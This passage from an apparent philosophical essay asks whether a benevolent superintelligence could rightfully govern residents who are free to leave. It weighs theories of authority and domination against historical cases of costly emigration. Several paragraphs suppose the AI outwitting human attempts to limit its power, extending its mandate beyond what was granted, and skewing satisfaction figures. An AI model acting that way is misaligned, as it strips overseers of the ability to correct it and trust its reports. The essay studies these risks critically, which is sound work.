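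Even if the evidence is good, Raz's theory may not give the ruler a right to govern. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a client might invest far better by doing whatever her financial adviser tells her, yet the adviser could not demand her obedience or hold her to account for ignoring him. Raz could answer that she is free not to pursue wealth at all, so the adviser is only making recommendations. But Raz also concedes that when his theory allows one person to impose a duty on another, the duty need not correspond to any right of the person who imposes it. So if Raz is correct, the woman may have a duty to put out her fire even though the ruler has no claim to her compliance, and a full right to rule includes such a claim.

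Thomas Christiano, a theorist of democracy, gives a more disturbing example. The Nazis ask George, who hates them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would do the job worse than anyone else they might appoint. Following their orders incompetently is the best way for George to act on his own reasons, so Raz's thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Requiring that George choose the job wouldn't avoid this result, because he did choose it. Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to accept the responsibility that comes with its power. The superintelligence could meet both conditions. But the example also supports the view that authority can exist only within a minimally just system, and people who think justice requires political equality will deny that the territory has such a system.

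### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. But he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that those people may rule. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows much more than her patient about his heart, yet her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. This weakens the comparison with cancer treatment that Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, used to defend handoff. Few people want a public vote on which drugs work, but most still think oncologists may not inject patients who refuse.

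The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line in a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. The court let judges consult the program but did not let it determine sentences. Researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Rost (2026) discusses the case in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* and argues that even excellent predictions would not have given the program the right to decide who goes to prison. He adds that judges can keep advice separate from decisions only while they can still judge independently. A judge would know that overruling a superintelligence was usually a mistake.

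Estlund does think that expertise could justify authority, but only if the claim to expertise were acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including many mistaken ones. He argued this in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006). Views such as crazy or vicious ones don't count. Suppose that Catholics are right about God and about what the law should be. Atheists who disagree are mistaken but not crazy, so being right does not entitle the Catholics to rule. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says the same of the Pope and of his own mother, "even if they do know best".

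His reason for doubting human experts applies to machines too. Educated people might share some bias that cancels the benefits of their education. Researchers now know to check for the effects of race, class, gender and religion, but it would be hasty to assume the list is complete. A resident could likewise suspect that the engineers who trained the superintelligence gave it a bias that nobody has thought to look for, and her suspicion would be reasonable even if it had no such bias.

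In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. But Estlund's case for democracy doesn't rest on numbers. He thinks democratic laws bind people because democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all reasonable views. If only fairness mattered, he says, people could flip a coin instead of voting. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where a jailer must not free a convict he privately thinks innocent, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. Estlund allows that a more accurate procedure than democracy may exist, and rule by the superintelligence could well be one.

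*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes a reply to the charge of fallacy from Jason Brennan, who would deny the vote to uninformed and irrational people. Brennan says the fallacy is to treat expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power, and that someone could avoid it by arguing only that ignorant people should not have power over others. But that argument would at most weaken the ten million's claim to govern one another, and would not give the superintelligence a claim to govern them.

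A superintelligence could pass Estlund's test more easily than economists could. If it had predicted epidemics correctly for fifty years, it would be unreasonable to deny that it knew more about them than the residents did. But much of government consists of decisions like whether to give a hospital bed to an old man or a child. Residents could more reasonably doubt the system's judgment on these, because accurate predictions don't show that a ruler has the right priorities.

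Inviting doubters to leave would not make the ruler's claim to expertise any more acceptable to them. A pope who ruled atheists by Catholic doctrine would not gain the right to do so by offering them tickets abroad. If every doubter left, the claim would be acceptable to everyone who remained. But Estlund's test is whether reasonable people could accept the claim, and reasonable doubters still count after they leave.

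Estlund also suggests that some refusals to consent might be void. Consent theorists agree that some consent is void, such as a promise made at gunpoint, but they treat every refusal as valid. If a refusal were void, the person who refused would be bound as if she had agreed. A defender could then say that it is wrong to refuse the authority of a ruler who prevents plagues, so it doesn't matter whether the people who refuse could have left. But a resident might refuse because she wants a ruler that she and her neighbours could dismiss, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that if an ordinary democracy would protect everyone tolerably well.

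### Well-kept pets

Estlund objects to an inference from competence to authority. Robert Sparrow objects to the power that a superintelligence would have, even if it were entirely friendly. His target is a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, that if we are lucky the machines may keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said that he would welcome this. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument, which with its supporting reasons runs roughly as follows:

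1. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices.
2. People would have no reliable control over whether or how it did so.
3. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.
4. People could not resist a superintelligence, because it could outwit their attempts to limit its power.
5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people, however well it treated them.
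6. People should want to be free, so they should not want such a system to exist.

The argument relies on Pettit's idea that a power can dominate people even if nobody uses it against them. The requirement that people be able to resist comes from Sparrow's account of free government, in which a government must justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. A superintelligence might consult people about everything and still leave them without this check, because they could do nothing if it stopped listening.

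Sparrow also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye. He says that we could not have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence, because we would not be its equals. This adds less than it seems to, because people often look much cleverer colleagues in the eye. The system's power to ruin them is what would make them lower their eyes, and the first four steps already cover that power.

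Engineers might try to build a system that could not want to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that a system with such limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. Luck gives the good answer that most people could not bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. But the ruler in the report's running example may still be able to turn on the residents.

Sparrow does not consider whether people could leave. If they could, they might escape the first step, since a ruler cannot interfere with someone beyond its reach. But a system that could defeat every human attempt to limit its power could presumably reach people in neighbouring countries too, so the programmer would be as much in its power after moving as before. She would be safe only if something kept the system inside its territory, such as an alliance of states that it couldn't beat. In that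 case people could resist it, and the fourth step would be false. Most of her protection would therefore come from whatever limits the system's power.

### God, aliens and parents

Luck first replies that Sparrow's argument would apply equally well to God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it or meet it as an equal. If a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, God's goodness would not remove the domination. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks the many people who hope God does exist, including some who don't believe, must reject one of the premises. He notes that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could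 sustain the kind of state he recommends.

Someone who dislikes the idea of a heavenly ruler can accept the comparison and keep the argument. People who welcome the idea may do so because God is good by definition, which no engineer can promise about a machine. Still, the parallel shows that many people don't treat freedom from domination as an absolute requirement. It also bears on exit, though Luck doesn't mention this. Nobody can leave God's rule, so if believers are right to welcome it, the freedom to leave can't be what makes a superior's power acceptable.

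Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free, and he supports this with two imagined futures. In one, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. Its inventions make people so decadent that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury, and end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. The other future is the same, except that the superintelligence can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. This superintelligence dominates humanity, yet the second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want a system that never acts against our interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all.

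The example is convincing about mass murder but less so about government, because a superintelligence could be permitted to stop a massacre without having any right to rule, just as a passer-by could be permitted to take a drunk stranger's keys.

It is also a problem for an unconditional right of exit. With such a right, the decadent humans could leave the system's jurisdiction and then attack the aliens. A ruler whose power is justified by its ability to prevent atrocities would have reason to stop some people from leaving, or to follow them. Open borders therefore fit Luck's argument only if someone else could restrain the people who leave.

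Luck proposes that people should want optimal freedom instead of maximal freedom. With optimal freedom, they would be as free as possible under a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right, given the value of the freedom they would lose. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child slightly too harshly. Such a ruler would probably let almost everyone leave, because forbidding people to leave is a severe restriction. The open border would then result from the ruler's good judgement, so it could not also be what gives the ruler its right to judge.

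Luck uses parenting as an everyday example of acceptable domination. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. Parents should still choose the least dominating way of raising them. Luck doesn't say that adults resemble children, and uses the case only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. But the differences between children and a ruler's subjects matter to whether a ruler could have a similar right. Children grow up and leave home, and until then a court can remove them from a cruel parent. The ten million have no court to appeal to, and those who can't emigrate will live under the ruler's power for life.

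Sparrow's argument still holds after this reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence could interfere with us in ways we couldn't control, and that its kindness wouldn't stop it from dominating us. But he shows that domination might be worth accepting, so it doesn't follow that nobody should want such a system to exist. He isn't confident that a real one would be the right kind of agent. Even if it were, his argument could give us reason to welcome it without making its rule legitimate, because being glad that a powerful being exists is different from owing it obedience.

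### Rulers whose reasons nobody can follow

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, considers a more modest arrangement than the standing example. A superintelligence handles only a specified task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and human institutions keep authority over everything else. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and they must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job, and asks whether it could meet six conditions, each of which he considers necessary. He draws them mostly from existing theories of government.

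Rost finds that it fails four of them for structural reasons, which would remain however engineers built it. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, but the other two call for new political theory. He discusses collective remedies, such as withdrawing the system's mandate, but not whether individuals could leave. The last column of the table adds that possibility.

| Condition | Rost's finding | What a right of exit could add |
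|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure; needs new theory | Evidence about results, but not about reasons |
| Accountability: the system must explain itself and face sanctions | Depends on technical progress | A sanction, if the system needs residents |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed | Nothing, since leavers don't switch it off |
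| Non-domination: people can contest and control its power | Structural failure; needs new theory | Escape for anyone who gets beyond its reach |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels of government can't | Structural failure; better institutions might help | A refuge from its growing mandate, if its mandate stops at the border |
| Resilience: society can cope if it fails | Structural failure; better institutions might help | Somewhere to go after a breakdown |

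A modest arrangement could turn into something like the standing example through the subsidiarity failure. Legislatures that saw the system perform well would sensibly give it more to do. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate so successfully that people approved afterwards. Because most problems overlap, it could often show that it needed to control something else to do its own job properly. Each extension might be democratic and reasonable, but together they could leave human governments with very little to decide.

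These results rest on Rost's claim that theories of government assume, without ever having needed to say so, that the minds of rulers and ruled are roughly similar. He calls this cognitive comparability. A diligent citizen could in principle follow even a 200-page judicial opinion. If people only lacked the tools to read a superintelligence's reasons, researchers could solve that problem. But Rost expects that people would be unable to follow its reasons even with full access, because a system restricted to reasoning that people could follow would lose much of its advantage.

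Legislators can require a central bank to publish its reasoning, and they can question or replace its governor. If the published minutes are obscure, questioning the governor may still work, and if she is evasive, they can appoint somebody else. These checks are useful partly because they don't all fail at once. With a superintelligence they would, because each check requires overseers who can tell whether the superintelligence is doing its job well. The checks on ancient Rome's emergency dictators also depended on overseers who could judge them. Cincinnatus, appointed dictator in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, but other powerful men could judge what he did and make trouble for him if he stayed.

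Rost anticipates the objection that judging a superintelligence by democratic and republican standards settles the result in advance. He answers that existing institutions fare differently under his conditions. Central banks, for example, largely satisfy accountability, while sentencing software does poorly on legitimacy. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between institutions, but not that each condition is necessary. A follower of Raz could drop the requirement that citizens understand the ruler's reasons and ask only whether the ruler serves them well. Under Rost's conditions, the superintelligence in the standing example does worse than his imagined system, because it decides everything and nobody can suspend it.

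Rost considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI ruler, because it lets people judge results without following the ruler's reasoning. But judging results requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and a superintelligence may change society so much that nobody knows. It could also influence the measurements. If the ruler reported that satisfaction with life had risen every year, residents might not be able to tell whether their lives had improved or the ruler had taught them to hope for less.

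Exit depends less than the other checks on people having minds comparable to their ruler's. A woman can notice that her sister abroad is happier without understanding the tax system, and she can move without first winning an argument with the ruler. Neighbouring countries also give her some idea of how life might have gone without that ruler. But if the ruler has taught her to want little, she won't want to leave. And she can act only on what she can see. If the ruler were running a one per cent risk each year of a disaster that would kill people on both sides of the border, neither her own life nor her sister's letters would show it.

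## States that let people leave at a price

How hard it is to leave a state depends partly on its rulers. Some have closed the border, as East Germany's did. Others have let people leave but made leaving expensive or dangerous. The princes of the Holy Roman Empire did this to subjects who rejected their religion, the Soviet government to Jews who wanted to move to Israel, and southern American states to Black farm workers after slavery ended. In all three cases, officials or judges could point to a rule or statement that people were free to go, so the cases show how far a formal freedom to leave can be from an effective one.

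### A prince's religion or another country

In the sixteenth century the Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of mostly German territories, each ruled by a prince, bishop or city council. After the Reformation divided them, the Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince decide whether his territory would be Catholic or Lutheran. Section 24, translated in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*, allowed subjects who disagreed with his choice to sell their property and settle elsewhere with their wives and children, once they had paid the customary sums for taxes and for release from servile obligations. Only Catholics and Lutherans had this right, because Section 17, in the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, excluded followers of every other faith from the peace.

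This settlement looks a lot like the argument that people consent by staying. The prince had authority over how his subjects worshipped, and dissenters got the right to leave instead of a say in the matter. But the princes granted that right to keep the peace. As Selig explains in *The Idea and Practice of the Ius Emigrandi*, they realised almost at once that if they chose their subjects' faith and gave dissenters no way to leave, they risked unrest and possibly civil war. Martin Luther also supported the right, saying that believers under a hostile authority should sell up and flee to another state because they must not cause unrest by resisting.

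The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, made it easier to stay. According to the treaty text published by German History in Documents and Images, rulers had to tolerate subjects of the other confession even if they had had no right to worship in 1624, the benchmark year. These subjects could pray at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith in other territories. They could not be excluded from guilds, hospitals or churchyards. Those who left could sell their property or have relatives manage it, and could return to visit it without a passport. The treaty extended the same rights to Calvinists. But it also mentioned subjects whose lord ordered them to emigrate, so it did not clearly forbid such orders.

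Leaving cost money from the start. Serfs first had to obtain their freedom. German History Intersections says that the right essentially excluded them until 1648, because their lords could refuse to release them. Selig thinks the right did cover serfs but adds that the peace confirmed their lords' power to refuse to release them, so a serf with an unwilling lord was probably no better off on Selig's reading. Free subjects had to pay a departure tax. The peace mentioned only customary charges, but in 1556 the bishop of Würzburg ordered a new tax on everyone who moved to a foreign lordship. According to Selig, princes, cities and nobles hurried to introduce such taxes, which raised money and showed publicly that their collectors were independent.

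By the eighteenth century, many rulers recognized the right to leave in little more than name. They thought a large population made a state rich and powerful, and decrees against emigration spread across Europe. In 1723 one of the empire's highest courts declared that taking the right away was contrary to German liberty, but nobody could enforce this against the king of Prussia.

It is hard to know how many people used the right. Niggemann, in *Confessional Migration*, reports estimates of half a million to a million religious migrants across all of early modern Europe. He thinks any total must be vague, because people moved for work, marriage and religion at the same time. Rulers whose lands had lost population to war competed for these migrants with tax exemptions, land and sometimes building materials.

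One of the largest departures was the expulsion of Protestants from Salzburg. In 1731 Leopold Anton von Firmian, the Catholic archbishop who ruled Salzburg, learned that far more Protestants lived in his Alpine valleys than he had expected. They petitioned in the name of some 19,000 people for freedom either to practise their religion or to emigrate without hindrance, according to Swabian Trek's *The Expulsion of the Salzburg Lutherans*. Firmian sent commissioners to the valleys and invited his subjects to state their grievances freely. In August, delegates set out for the imperial diet with lists of 17,764 Protestants. Austrian officials arrested most of the delegates and took the lists. By October Firmian's government was asking local officials how much land and money the people on those lists had.

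Firmian then issued an edict that used one of the petitioners' two requests, their stated wish to emigrate, as grounds for ordering them to leave on terms they had not wanted. *Swabian Trek* notes that the Peace of Westphalia gave dissenters at least three years to settle their affairs. But Theibault, in *Salzburg Expulsion*, says that Firmian gave landless Protestants a week and householders two months. Firmian had tried to avoid the treaty's protections by describing the Protestants as sectarians outside the recognised confessions, and later as rebels.

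The order affected more than 20,000 people. The first exiles left at the end of November and wandered through southern Germany all winter without finding a permanent home. The following spring King Frederick William I of Prussia offered them land in East Prussia, which plague and war had depopulated, as German History in Documents and Images' *Allegorical Depiction of King Frederick William I* explains. The exiles had somewhere to go because he needed settlers. This was the same king against whom nobody could enforce the right to leave in 1723. The Salzburgers walked to Prussia in 26 groups of about 800, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Salzburg Protestants on their Way to Prussia in the Year 1732*, and 12,000 of them had settled in East Prussia by 1734.

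Protestants who wanted to stay had to pass as Catholics. In the Gastein valley, 61 townsmen and farmers told the commissioners they were Lutherans. Within days, 16 Lutherans went to the local court and asked to be recorded as Catholics again. They said others had misled them, but they were probably afraid of what would happen to them. In September soldiers arrested suspected leaders at night. It would have been a mistake to infer from the 16 staying that they had accepted the archbishop's religion.

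Selig quotes Thomas Hobbes, who recognised only two ways to leave a country, by permission or by banishment. The princes at Augsburg gave people permission to leave, and the archbishop of Salzburg used that permission to banish people. A ruler who can order anyone who complains to leave may find an open border useful for getting rid of critics. So the freedom to leave can count in a ruler's favour only if people are also free to stay without conforming. Even a kind ruler might undermine that freedom. The superintelligence in the standing example might sincerely believe that a resident who kept publishing pamphlets against it would be happier abroad, and tell her so every week.

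The prospect of losing subjects also didn't restrain Firmian, because he wanted the Lutherans gone. Townspeople in Gastein, who expected to lose customers, urged them to swear the Catholic oath and stay, but had no power over the policy.

Many rulers who let people leave did not think their authority depended on doing so. In 1764 the prince-bishop of Würzburg declared that subjects could not withdraw at will from the obedience they owed him. If he was right, his subjects did not add to his authority by staying.

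### The Soviet diploma tax

The Soviet government treated emigration as something it granted case by case. In February 1971 the newspaper Izvestia wrote that state institutions carefully considered applications to join relatives in Israel and did not prevent Jews from leaving, according to Refusenik Project's *Leaving Paradise*. In August 1972 the government adopted two decrees, printed in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Full Texts of Visa Fee Laws*, that required anyone emigrating to a non-socialist country to repay the state for their higher education, including graduate study and medical internships.

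Emigrants already paid 500 rubles for an exit permit and 400 to renounce their citizenship, according to *The Soviet and the Jews*, an October sermon by Silver (1972). The new charges were much larger, ranging from 4,800 rubles for a teachers' college education to 21,000 for a PhD, according to Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?*, while JTA's *Soviets Impose Stiff Costs* reported 4,500 for a humanities graduate. Time reported that the average graduate earned 120 to 150 rubles a month.

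| Charge | Rubles | Months of a graduate's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Exit permit and renouncing citizenship | 900 | 6 to 7.5 |
| Humanities degree | 4,500 | 30 to 37.5 |
| Teachers' college | 4,800 | 32 to 40 |
| PhD | 21,000 | 140 to 175 |

Even these figures understate how hard the charges were to pay, because living expenses took about 120 rubles a month, according to the Refusenik Project's estimate. Someone who earned 150 and saved the rest would have needed more than 13 years to pay the charge for a teachers' college education, and 58 years for a PhD.

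According to JTA's *Goldmann Says Exit Boosts Conflict with Soviet Values*, Vladimir Zaslavsky of Moscow was the first Jew reported to face the charge. Officials told him that his visa was available for 15,000 rubles. He reportedly could not afford this, so he could not use his formal permission to leave.

Officials told other applicants to get relatives abroad to pay, although the charge was 35 per cent higher in dollars. Time estimated that this could cost Jews around the world well over $500 million. Jewish leaders meeting in London refused to pay anything, because they rejected the idea that any government could buy and sell people. Nativ Education's *Anat Zalmanson-Kuznetsov*, teaching material about the period, says that applicants could not legally accept foreign money.

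Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* says that the number of Jews who received exit visas kept growing, but so did the number of refuseniks, those the state refused to let go. JTA's *Soviet Clarification of Head Tax Welcomed but Still Unacceptable* reported a Soviet official's claim that 95.5 per cent of Jewish applicants received visas in 1972, a figure that Jewish activists in Moscow disputed. JTA's *Soviet Union Defends Education Tax* quotes a Soviet press release that put the rate at 99.5 per cent for people who applied to go to Israel.

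Even if the higher figure were correct, it would be weak evidence that people were free to leave, because it leaves out everyone who never applied. If a thousand scientists want to go, the charge deters 950, and the state approves the other 50, the state can truthfully report that it approved every application. The superintelligence could report the same about its open border, and its figures would not include the man on dialysis.

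Those who applied and failed still had to live under the government they had tried to leave. According to the Wende Museum, the authorities used the refuseniks' suffering to intimidate others thinking of emigrating. A group in Kiev wrote to the American people that "the laws of this country no longer protect us". Hirschman thought a credible threat to leave could make complaints more effective. But a refusenik had shown that she wanted to leave and had not gained the power to do so, which could leave her worse off than if she had said nothing.

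Soviet officials defended the tax by arguing that the state had paid for the emigrants' education and that Soviet society would lose the benefit when they left. "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel," one official said. Sam also thinks that emigrants may owe repayment for their education. But the Soviet tax was a strange way to collect such a debt, because an engineer who moved to another socialist country took the same education with him and owed nothing under the decree.

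JTA's *New Exit Fees Represent Debt for Schooling* reported that five Jewish families told finance officials they couldn't afford the charge. The officials replied that the families should be grateful not to be paying for nurseries, schools, flats and medical care too, and that the whole Jewish intelligentsia was in "non-redeemable debt" to Soviet society. If a government requires people to repay a debt before they leave, and the debt can never be repaid, it never has to let them go.

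A very good ruler could make this argument more convincingly than the Soviet government did. If the superintelligence has cured a woman's cancer and given her thirty more years, it could send her an enormous bill without exaggerating the value of what she received. She could reply that she never agreed to stay in return for these benefits. She may have reason to be grateful, and perhaps to pay something towards the next patient's treatment, but neither reason gives the ruler a right to hold her until she has paid.

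Some of the pressure on the Soviet government came from abroad. The Jackson-Vanik amendment to the American Trade Act of 1974 tied trade relations with communist countries to how they treated people who wanted to emigrate. Congress passed it after the diploma tax, according to Nativ Education. This kind of pressure can work even when the ruler doesn't mind losing the emigrants, as long as the ruler wants something else, such as trade. So an alliance of democracies might try to keep the superintelligence's border open by threatening to stop trading with it, but the threat wouldn't work if the superintelligence could make everything it needed at home.

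### Free workers in the American South

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, except as a punishment for crime. Freed people could then legally choose their employer and move to another state, but white southerners still wanted their labour. Southern states first restricted freed people through laws known as "black codes". *Bailey v. Alabama 219 U.S. 219 (1911)*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that some states turned to other methods after the codes had gone. Two of these methods, a tax on recruiters and a law about debt, came before the Supreme Court.

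The recruiters, known as emigrant agents, hired workers in one state for jobs in another. In 1898 Georgia imposed an annual tax on them of $500 for each county where they did business. Anyone who failed to register or pay could be jailed or fined at least double the tax. Officials in Morgan County jailed R. A. Williams under the tax law, and he argued that the tax restricted citizens' right to move between states.

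In *Williams v. Fears* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that people have such a right but upheld the tax. Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that it affected departure only "incidentally and remotely", since the individual labourer was "left free to come and go at pleasure". He saw no intention to stop the business, because Georgia taxed some other occupations just as heavily, including dealers in futures, who paid $1,000 for each county. He also declined to call it unreasonable for a state to distinguish between businesses that encouraged workers to leave and those that encouraged them to stay. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented.

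The labourer didn't pay this tax himself, but it could still affect whether he left. An agent who hired 50 workers in a county would have had to recover $10 for each, from either the employer or the worker. Some agents might not have come, and a worker who had never left his county might then not have heard of a job elsewhere. The North Carolina Supreme Court read a similar law as covering only agents who recruited for others. It thought applying the law to an employer who came to hire for his own business would raise serious constitutional objections.

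The law could make leaving a crime for workers who owed money. In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm hand, agreed to work for the Riverside Company in Montgomery County, Alabama, for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15 and would withhold $1.25 a month, so repaying the advance would take the full year. He worked through January and a few days of February, then left without repaying the money.

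Alabama punished workers who took an advance with intent to defraud. Intent was hard to prove in court, so in 1903 the legislature let juries convict on evidence that a worker had left without just cause and had not repaid the advance. The state's rules of evidence also barred the accused from testifying about motives he had not told anyone. A jury convicted Bailey, and the court fined him $30, with 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay the fine and costs.

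Workers did leave, despite these laws. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who would have upheld Bailey's conviction, thought a jury might know that labourers commonly took advances for part of the season and then went to a neighbouring plantation in the hope of higher wages. In Taylor's terms, plantations were competing for workers, and Alabama's legislature had already tried to limit this competition. A 1901 law made it a crime for a worker to leave before his contract ended and sign a similar one elsewhere without telling his new employer about the old one. Alabama's own courts struck it down. In later decades, so many Black workers left the South that planters had to change how they farmed.

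Workers who stayed in debt had to work under the threat of prosecution. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law, seven to two. Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the majority that it was "peculiarly effective as against the poor and the ignorant". He quoted another court's view that fear of criminal punishment keeps a worker from leaving more surely than any guard his employer could post. Like Hume's peasant, Bailey had little money to leave with, but unlike the peasant, he also risked hard labour if he left.

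LPE Project's *State Power and the Construction of Contractual Freedom* describes the Alabama law as part of "Jim Crow neoslavery", a wider system for controlling Black workers under segregation. Hughes and Holmes both set race aside and asked how they would judge the law if New York or Idaho had passed it. Hughes still recognized the compulsion, but this approach left out why Alabama's Black workers were so exposed to it.

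Hughes and Holmes disagreed about whether an earlier promise can justify making it hard to leave. Holmes thought that the law already gives people reasons to keep all kinds of promises, usually by making them pay damages if they don't. He thought a fine added to those reasons, and that prison might be necessary for someone who couldn't pay it. If the contract was fair, he saw no reason the state shouldn't help enforce it. Hughes replied that Bailey's promise made him liable for the employer's loss but could not entitle anyone to force him to work. He held that compulsory service to pay off a debt was servitude, even if the debtor had agreed to work it off.

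Hughes was interpreting a constitutional ban on servitude, but his reasoning also bears on consent to government. Suppose the programmer promises to live under the superintelligence's rule for life in exchange for a house. Holmes's reasoning could support punishing her for breaking her word if she later wants to leave. She might have to pay for the house on Hughes's reasoning, but her promise could not justify keeping her there. I find Hughes more persuasive, especially about political authority, which is more open-ended than a year's farm work. His argument is a reason to doubt Otsuka's view that equals could sign away the freedom to leave.

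The Court also used different tests for a right of exit in the two cases. In *Williams*, Fuller considered the labourer free to go because the law required nothing of him. In *Bailey*, Hughes looked at what the law would do to a poor worker in practice, whatever its stated purpose. Fuller's test measures formal exit, while Hughes's comes much closer to measuring effective exit. Hughes's test is the better one if a ruler's right to govern depends on whether people are really free to leave.

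### What a person may have to pay

People in the three cases faced five main kinds of obstacle to leaving. The ruler can remove some of them by changing its own rules, but others depend on foreign governments or on the person's family.

| Exit cost | Example | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Soviet charges for degrees and exit permits; Georgia's tax on recruiters | The ruler |
| Forfeited property | Salzburg householders with two months to settle their affairs | The ruler, by allowing more time or letting leavers keep what they own |
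| Retaliation | The treatment of refuseniks; Bailey's sentence | The ruler, though people may still fear it after it stops |
| Closed destinations | Salzburg exiles with no permanent home in the winter of 1731 | Other governments |
| Family left behind | Relatives who cannot get permission to leave, or do not want to go | The ruler and other governments, by allowing visits and family moves; relatives decide the rest |

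One burden of leaving can make another worse. A Salzburg farmer with two months to leave had little chance to wait for a good price, especially if his neighbours were selling too, so he had less money to live on while he looked for a new home. The Peace of Westphalia had addressed this by letting emigrants keep their land, have relatives manage it and come back to visit. A Soviet emigrant, by contrast, had to renounce her citizenship, so if her parents stayed behind, she could no longer return to them as a citizen.

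None of these rulers was benevolent towards the people who wanted to leave. Firmian wanted religious uniformity, Soviet officials wanted to keep their engineers, and southern employers wanted cheap labour. So the cases are poor evidence of how often a kind ruler would charge exit fees or punish applicants. The ruler in the standing example does not punish leavers' families, and would have little reason to fine the leavers or take their savings. But it could not make a foreign hospital accept the man on dialysis, or persuade his daughter to go with him without pressuring her.

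A ruler could also interfere with leaving out of kindness. Fuller defended regulating emigrant agents partly because citizens might otherwise be "exposed to misfortunes". A superintelligence that cared about its residents would worry about this more sincerely than Georgia probably did. If foreign recruiters exaggerated the wages abroad or played down the cost of medical care, it might restrict what they could say. Residents would then hear fewer false promises, but they would depend on the ruler to tell them which foreign offers were worth accepting.

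## A model company town and religious communities

The superintelligence gives its residents strong reasons to stay, whereas the archbishop of Salzburg, the Soviet government and Alabama's planters gave people strong reasons to leave. A closer comparison is therefore with communities that people were often glad to live in, such as a town that an American manufacturer built for its workers in the 1880s. Hutterite and Amish communities are closer in another way, because they look after people from birth and let them leave but do little to prepare them for life elsewhere.

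### A town with one owner

In about 1880 the Pullman Palace Car Company, which made luxury railway carriages, began building a town for its workers on empty land some ten miles from Chicago. By September 1884 about 8,200 people lived there. The economist Richard Ely visited for ten days and described the town in *Pullman* (1885). Brick houses stood behind trimmed lawns, and even the cheapest flats had water and gas. About seven residents in every thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of Hyde Park, the municipality that included Pullman. Part of the gap was probably because people who moved to Pullman for work were fairly young and fit. Men injured at work usually received full pay, and the company found a job as a janitor for one who was partly paralysed.

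The company expected a return of at least 6 per cent on everything it built and did not regard the town as charity. Its defenders argued that other employers would copy the town only if it made money. The library charged three dollars a year, and the only church building stood empty because no congregation could afford the rent.

No resident owned any land or buildings. The company made every municipal decision except those about running the school. When a senior officer wanted a census, he told a subordinate to take one. The company could end any tenancy on ten days' notice without giving a reason. The town had no newspaper, and workers believed that company spies were watching them. Ely got some of his information by chatting with several shoemakers while they sewed buttons back on his wife's boots. Some of the men wanted to insure one another against accidents, but the authorities disapproved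 and the plan went no further.

Ely thought residents could escape the company's power "only by emigration". He called its rule "benevolent, well wishing feudalism".

People left Pullman all the time. One woman who had lived there for two years told Ely that only three of the families she knew had been there when she arrived, and that residents called living there "camping out". But many who left dissatisfied came back because they couldn't find what they had got used to anywhere else. Their return is much better evidence of what people want than Hume's peasant staying in his village, because they had tried both places and could afford to move between them.

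Still, they probably preferred Pullman's houses and clean air, which doesn't mean they thought the company had a right to govern them. Ely found that residents admired anyone who managed to "beat the company".

The freedom to leave probably also helped people who never used it. Ely found that wages in Pullman matched those nearby, and the company could hardly have paid much less while Chicago was hiring. But being able to leave did not get residents a newspaper or a say in running the town. The company could fill its houses without offering either, because enough people would do without them in return for a good house. Competition between places gives people what they are prepared to move for, and few people will move to gain a say in local government.

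### When the company's interests changed

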